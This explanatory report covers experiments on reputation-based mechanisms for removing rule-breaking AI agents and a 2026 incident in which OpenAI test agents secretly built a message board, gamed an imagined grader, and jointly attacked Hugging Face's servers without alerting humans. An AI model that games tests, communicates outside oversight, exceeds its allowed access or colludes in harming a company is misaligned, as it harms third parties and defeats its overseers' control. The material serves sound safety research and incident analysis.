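By the end, triggering a check would take four agents with this EscRepVote score. After three false reports, an agent needs 36 true reports in total to return to 2/3, compared with 6 under RepVote. An agent that files 300 reports and keeps its score at 2/3 or higher throughout can include 100 false ones under RepVote but only 9 under EscRepVote.

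The growing penalty would eventually silence honest agents too. Suppose the checker rejects 10% of an honest agent's reports because either the agent or the checker made a mistake. The agent's score would be 0.67 after 20 reports and 0.36 after 100. This hardly matters over 15 rounds, but a permanent system would need a way to expire old errors.

### How well the repairs worked

Ye and Steinhardt's best mechanism removed half as many compliant agents as the simple rule did at the same rate of correct removals. The table shows their overall score, which compares the share of rule-breakers removed with the share of compliant agents removed. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better. The "prompted" agents were explicitly told to file false reports.

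| Mechanism | Marketing, trained | Chatbot, trained | Fishery, trained | Marketing, prompted | Chatbot, prompted | Fishery, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

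No mechanism was best in every setting. Backfire did very well against agents that lied constantly, because each lie put them at risk of removal, but it did worse than chance against the trained agents in the chatbot arena. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the safer choice for an owner who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. It removes bad agents more slowly, because a false report only reduces the reporting agent's influence, and a bad agent stays until others report it for breaking a rule.

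The scoring may be a little unfair to Backfire. It treated an agent as compliant if the agent never broke the arena's rules, and the marketing rules covered advertisements but not reports. Removing an agent that advertised honestly but lied about its rivals could therefore count as wrongful.

All these figures depend on a language model's judgement of who broke the rules. When Ye and Steinhardt compared this judge with a stronger model, the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents. The original judge missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the stronger one found, so some of the "false" reports may have been true. Both judges were OpenAI models and may make some of the same mistakes. Still, errors of this size are unlikely to explain the large differences between the mechanisms.

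A more serious limitation is that Ye and Steinhardt chose how many bad agents there were and how they became bad, so the experiment can't show how common false reports would be among ordinary agents. The trained agents are the more worrying case because nobody told them to lie about rivals, and the same pattern appeared when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the training with a model from a different developer. A few trained agents also used private messages to threaten rivals or to recruit others to report those rivals. The experiment didn't test posts that a determined attacker might write to fool the small checking model.

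### Deterring an agent or taking it out

Removal can reduce violations without changing any agent's behaviour. Suppose five of ten agents each break a rule in 60% of rounds, for an average of three violations a round. Removing three of those five cuts the average to 1.2. A threat that led all five to cut their rate to 24% would have the same effect. An owner who counted only violations couldn't tell which had happened.

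The difference matters when the owner of a removed agent can start another copy, which will behave as badly as the original unless the threat deters it too. But a removed agent can't do any more harm, while a threat weakens as the task nears its end.

Suppose a selfish marketing agent earns 4 votes a round and can gain 2 extra votes by making a false claim, but then faces a 10% chance of removal. If n rounds remain, its expected loss is 0.1 × 4 × n votes, so the claim is a bad choice only when more than five rounds remain. An agent that gives no weight to later rounds will make the claim no matter how many remain.

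Wrongful removals also weaken the threat of removal. If compliant agents face a 9% chance of removal, making the false claim adds only one percentage point to that risk. With ten rounds left, the claim then loses the agent an expected 0.4 votes and still gains it 2. The simple rule is therefore unfair to compliant agents and gives selfish ones little reason to comply.

Ye and Steinhardt's scores measure how accurately a mechanism removes agents, and can't separate the effect of removing rule-breakers from the effect of deterring them. One violation makes an agent a rule-breaker for the whole run, so removing it counts as correct even if it has since stopped breaking the rules. The public goods experiments are better evidence on deterrence, because no agent leaves the game and any change in contributions is therefore a change in behaviour. In those experiments, punishment deterred some models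 but not others.

A researcher could separate the two effects by announcing removals without carrying them out in some groups, and carrying them out unannounced in others. Fewer violations in the groups that heard only the announcement would be evidence of deterrence. Ye and Steinhardt also suggest milder penalties such as temporary suspension, which would do less harm to wrongly accused agents but might deter less. Suspension would also let researchers see whether an agent behaves differently when it comes back.

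## A real incident: the OpenAI agents' message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to write to one another, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and took some private data.

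There were warnings before the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking for a missing file. In late June, staff following up a security alert found agents exchanging notes during an ExploitGym test, but advised that the test could continue. An outage in early July led OpenAI to rebuild the service that carried the notes, and the rebuild erased them. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were writing to one another again. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

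Much of the evidence about the agents' behaviour comes from an investigation by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. Most of the records had small gaps. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

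### A check that didn't exist

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break into the program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit such flaws, and it used a correct flag as the proxy.

Some of the tasks are impossible because their flaws can't be used to reach the flag. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

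The instructions told agents to use only the given flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so submitting it would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

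The agents spent days trying to fool this imaginary check. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls this a "failed metagame" because the agents reasoned about how to beat the grading and gained nothing from it.

The attack grew out of this effort, because agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems held information about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. An AI model classified the agents' interests and motives, and METR had no time to check the results closely. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI incidents, points out that Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after the solutions.

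The agents expected the scorer to disqualify them for cheating, but they tried to hide the cheating instead of stopping. In the four-agent team, a fine for cheating made idling the best choice. The OpenAI agents, however, rarely gave up, and honest work could not succeed on an impossible task. An approved way to report a broken task might have helped, as it did with GPT-5 in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

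### Assignments, holds and signatures

The main board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The founder soon handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent became the main organiser and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents it chose often passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this organiser.

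The agents also developed rules for shared files and tools. A file could have an "owner", and agents could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because only the owner was supposed to change it. The teammate looked at how another agent had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

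These rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then treated their silence as consent. Another found that someone had changed its files despite a hold. OpenAI quotes a complaint that a group of agents was blocking others' work and had "ignored our pause requests".

On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and posted 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

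A reputation needs a name that others can't take over, and a signature gives an agent one. The agents used signatures mainly to show that an order was genuine. An agent could create a second key under a new name, so signatures alone wouldn't have stopped a cheat from returning as a newcomer.

### Agents that risked their own results

An agent could easily have read everyone else's findings and contributed nothing. METR didn't notice the kind of free-riding it had in mind, such as agents working only on their own tasks while urging others to do work that benefited everyone. Agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, and a few did little else. But most shared discoveries freely, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly.

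Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. One volunteered for a test that might crash its system and promised to report back, but was never heard from again. Others on the board warned everyone not to repeat the test. Organisers looked for volunteers among agents that had little budget left, and sometimes pressured them. When one agent tried to postpone an experiment it had agreed to run, another urged it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds", and the first agent appears to have run the experiment.

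Many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway and that they therefore had little to lose. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of passing its task, and running an experiment would reduce that chance to zero but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the other agents would gain two passes and the volunteer would lose 0.05 of one. A selfish agent would still refuse, because it gets none of the benefit. At least one agent did drop an experiment, minutes before submitting its answer, because the risk to its own result was too high.

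The test's structure made cooperation easier because one agent could pass without hurting another's chances, whereas in Ye and Steinhardt's marketing contest each agent gained votes by getting rivals removed. That explains why the agents had no reason to harm one another, but not why some gave up their own chances of passing when no owner had offered them a bonus for doing so.

The agents thus largely avoided free-riding, which ruins many groups, even though they had no owner to punish it. Their cooperation was also collusion, like the price-fixing by selling agents, because it harmed Hugging Face and undermined OpenAI's test. The incident would have been worse if the agents had been more willing to cooperate.

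### Few objections and no reports

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them soon joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. Participation was about 20% until one agent showed that the attack could work, and then it rose rapidly.

The agents generally knew this was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that declined to take part because the activity was malicious. *Deviant Machines* quotes a differently worded refusal from OpenAI's account, in which an agent called the attack "clearly unethical", so there were probably others. Another agent kept using its access to Hugging Face but decided not to delete or restart anything there.

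METR also searched all the records for agents that thought of warning a person. It found between three and six, none of which did. One decided that reporting the problem wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach a person, but didn't look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

An owner could give agents a clear way to report problems, but that might not be enough. Zarov and colleagues trained a model for teamwork, and it almost stopped alerting human evaluators, even when it refused to join an attack.

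One objection did stop a plan. An agent that had found a way to send email wanted to ask the owner of a private dataset for access, and it first invited the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected to deceiving someone by email appears to be the same one whose discoveries had made the attack possible, so it was apparently willing to break into a company's systems.

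This suggests that agents might have listened if their peers had raised more objections. Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. But agents could also push one another toward harm. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it shouldn't harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted GO and set a six-minute deadline.

The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. They seem to have cared about consequences for their score or their next step, and to have thought little about what might happen once a person found out.

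### Why they did it

OpenAI's explanation starts with training that rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced the behavior. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common as training went on. This is good evidence that the habit existed before July, but it can't show how much less the agents would have cheated without those rewards.

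Persistence probably also contributed. OpenAI gave agents different limits on how much they could reason, and agents with higher limits were more likely to use the board. Because OpenAI set the limits, the difference can't just be due to more determined agents choosing to work longer. But a longer run also gives an agent more time to come across the board. An agent with a 1% chance of finding it each hour has about a 10% chance of finding it within 10 hours and 63% within 100 hours, even if it never becomes more willing to break rules.

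A third explanation is that training for teamwork also encouraged unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents using an official communication tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool found other ways to communicate, and training reinforced this too. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The research model had also been in training while the earlier notes were in use, so it may have learned that looking for other agents could be useful.

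Teamwork training could explain both why agents communicated and why they followed one another's orders. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. METR didn't investigate the training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own review.

The influence of other agents' example is the hardest to measure. Some agents cited it as a reason to continue, and Vaid's experiments show that one agent's cheating can cause others to cheat. But the agents on the board weren't a random sample. They were at most about 6% of those OpenAI had started, and they usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so they might have broken other rules without any encouragement.

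The test conditions also mattered, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and software from its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. That is a large effect without any threat of a penalty, but a large group could still be at risk. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would break out under the test conditions. A hundredfold reduction would still leave 10, and one agent is enough to start a message board.

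### What the case suggests about other groups

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published an analysis of the incident by its research strategist, Anderson. He argues that being in a group made the agents' misbehaviour worse, partly because they justified the attack by pointing to one another and partly because they shared methods that many of them couldn't have found alone. Safety tests on single agents would miss both effects.

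Anderson also recommends that the model monitoring a group come from a different family than the agents it monitors, because when agents' goals depend on their situation, the same circumstances can lead many of them to the same harmful behaviour at about the same time. This happened to hundreds of these agents while they were trying to pass a test. As far as anyone knows, they were not secretly pursuing the same harmful goal everywhere, which is the subject of many worries about AI.

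Anderson's most speculative claim is that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents. An agent has more reason to recruit others when its goal is too ambitious to reach alone. Groups that survive attempts to remove them will also tend to be more persistent. The July agents fit the first part of this argument, since they looked for help when they got stuck. But as he acknowledges, they kept to the unambitious goal of passing their tests.

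He is also cautious about the influence of peers. The agents that found the board were already misbehaving to some extent, which may have made them easier to persuade. This may also explain why he knew of none that tried to report or stop the others. He was writing before the main investigations came out.

The UK's AISI announced a similar case in August. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and the model pressed a volunteer who maintained open-source software to accept malicious code.

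### How reliable the account is

METR's figures cover most of the activity on the board. Of 100 messages it picked at random, METR could link 99 to agents whose records it had. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but it might have missed more careful ones.

The analysis is weaker. There was far too much text for the three investigators to read, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make the group look better organised or better intentioned than it was. METR found no sign that the agents doing the analysis lied, but couldn't rule it out.

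This matters most for findings that something didn't happen. If METR's agents overlooked subtle free-riding or a few attempts to alert people, the investigators would probably never have known. The large counts are more reliable, because a few mistakes would hardly affect the finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators and could remove confidential details. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and stands by its conclusions. It acknowledges that it made some decisions about the text partly to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI didn't publish the exact prompt, which makes it harder to judge how much its wording contributed.

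Even a perfect account would describe only one incident, which involved an unreleased model, many impossible tasks, unusually large budgets and reduced safeguards. It couldn't show how often ordinary groups of agents would do the same, or whether a threat of removal would have stopped these agents.

Researchers have since tried to recreate parts of the incident. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) divides it into four steps, including asking other agents for help and sharing methods of attack. Some of the steps were fairly minor on their own, and the harm came from combining them across thousands of runs. The usual tests look for one kind of misbehaviour in one run, so they would miss this.

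*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) adds a comparison that the real case lacked. In one version of its experiment, a single line in the agents' configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule prohibited messages. In the other, that line listed a read-only source of files instead, although the board was still running. Listing the board was enough to start agents coordinating on it, and a difference this large between the versions would be very unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.0003). The replication didn't reproduce the sharing of access keys, however, because none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board.
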